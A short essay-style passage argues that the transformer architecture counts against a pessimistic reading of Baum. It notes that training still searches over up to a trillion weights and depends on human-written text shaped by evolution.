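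The transformer, which eight researchers published in 2017, is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Baum, because people found it without rerunning evolution. But the transformer is a short program that still has to be trained, and training is another search, which adjusts up to a trillion weights using about 10²⁴ operations. That search also relies on text written by people, whose brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.
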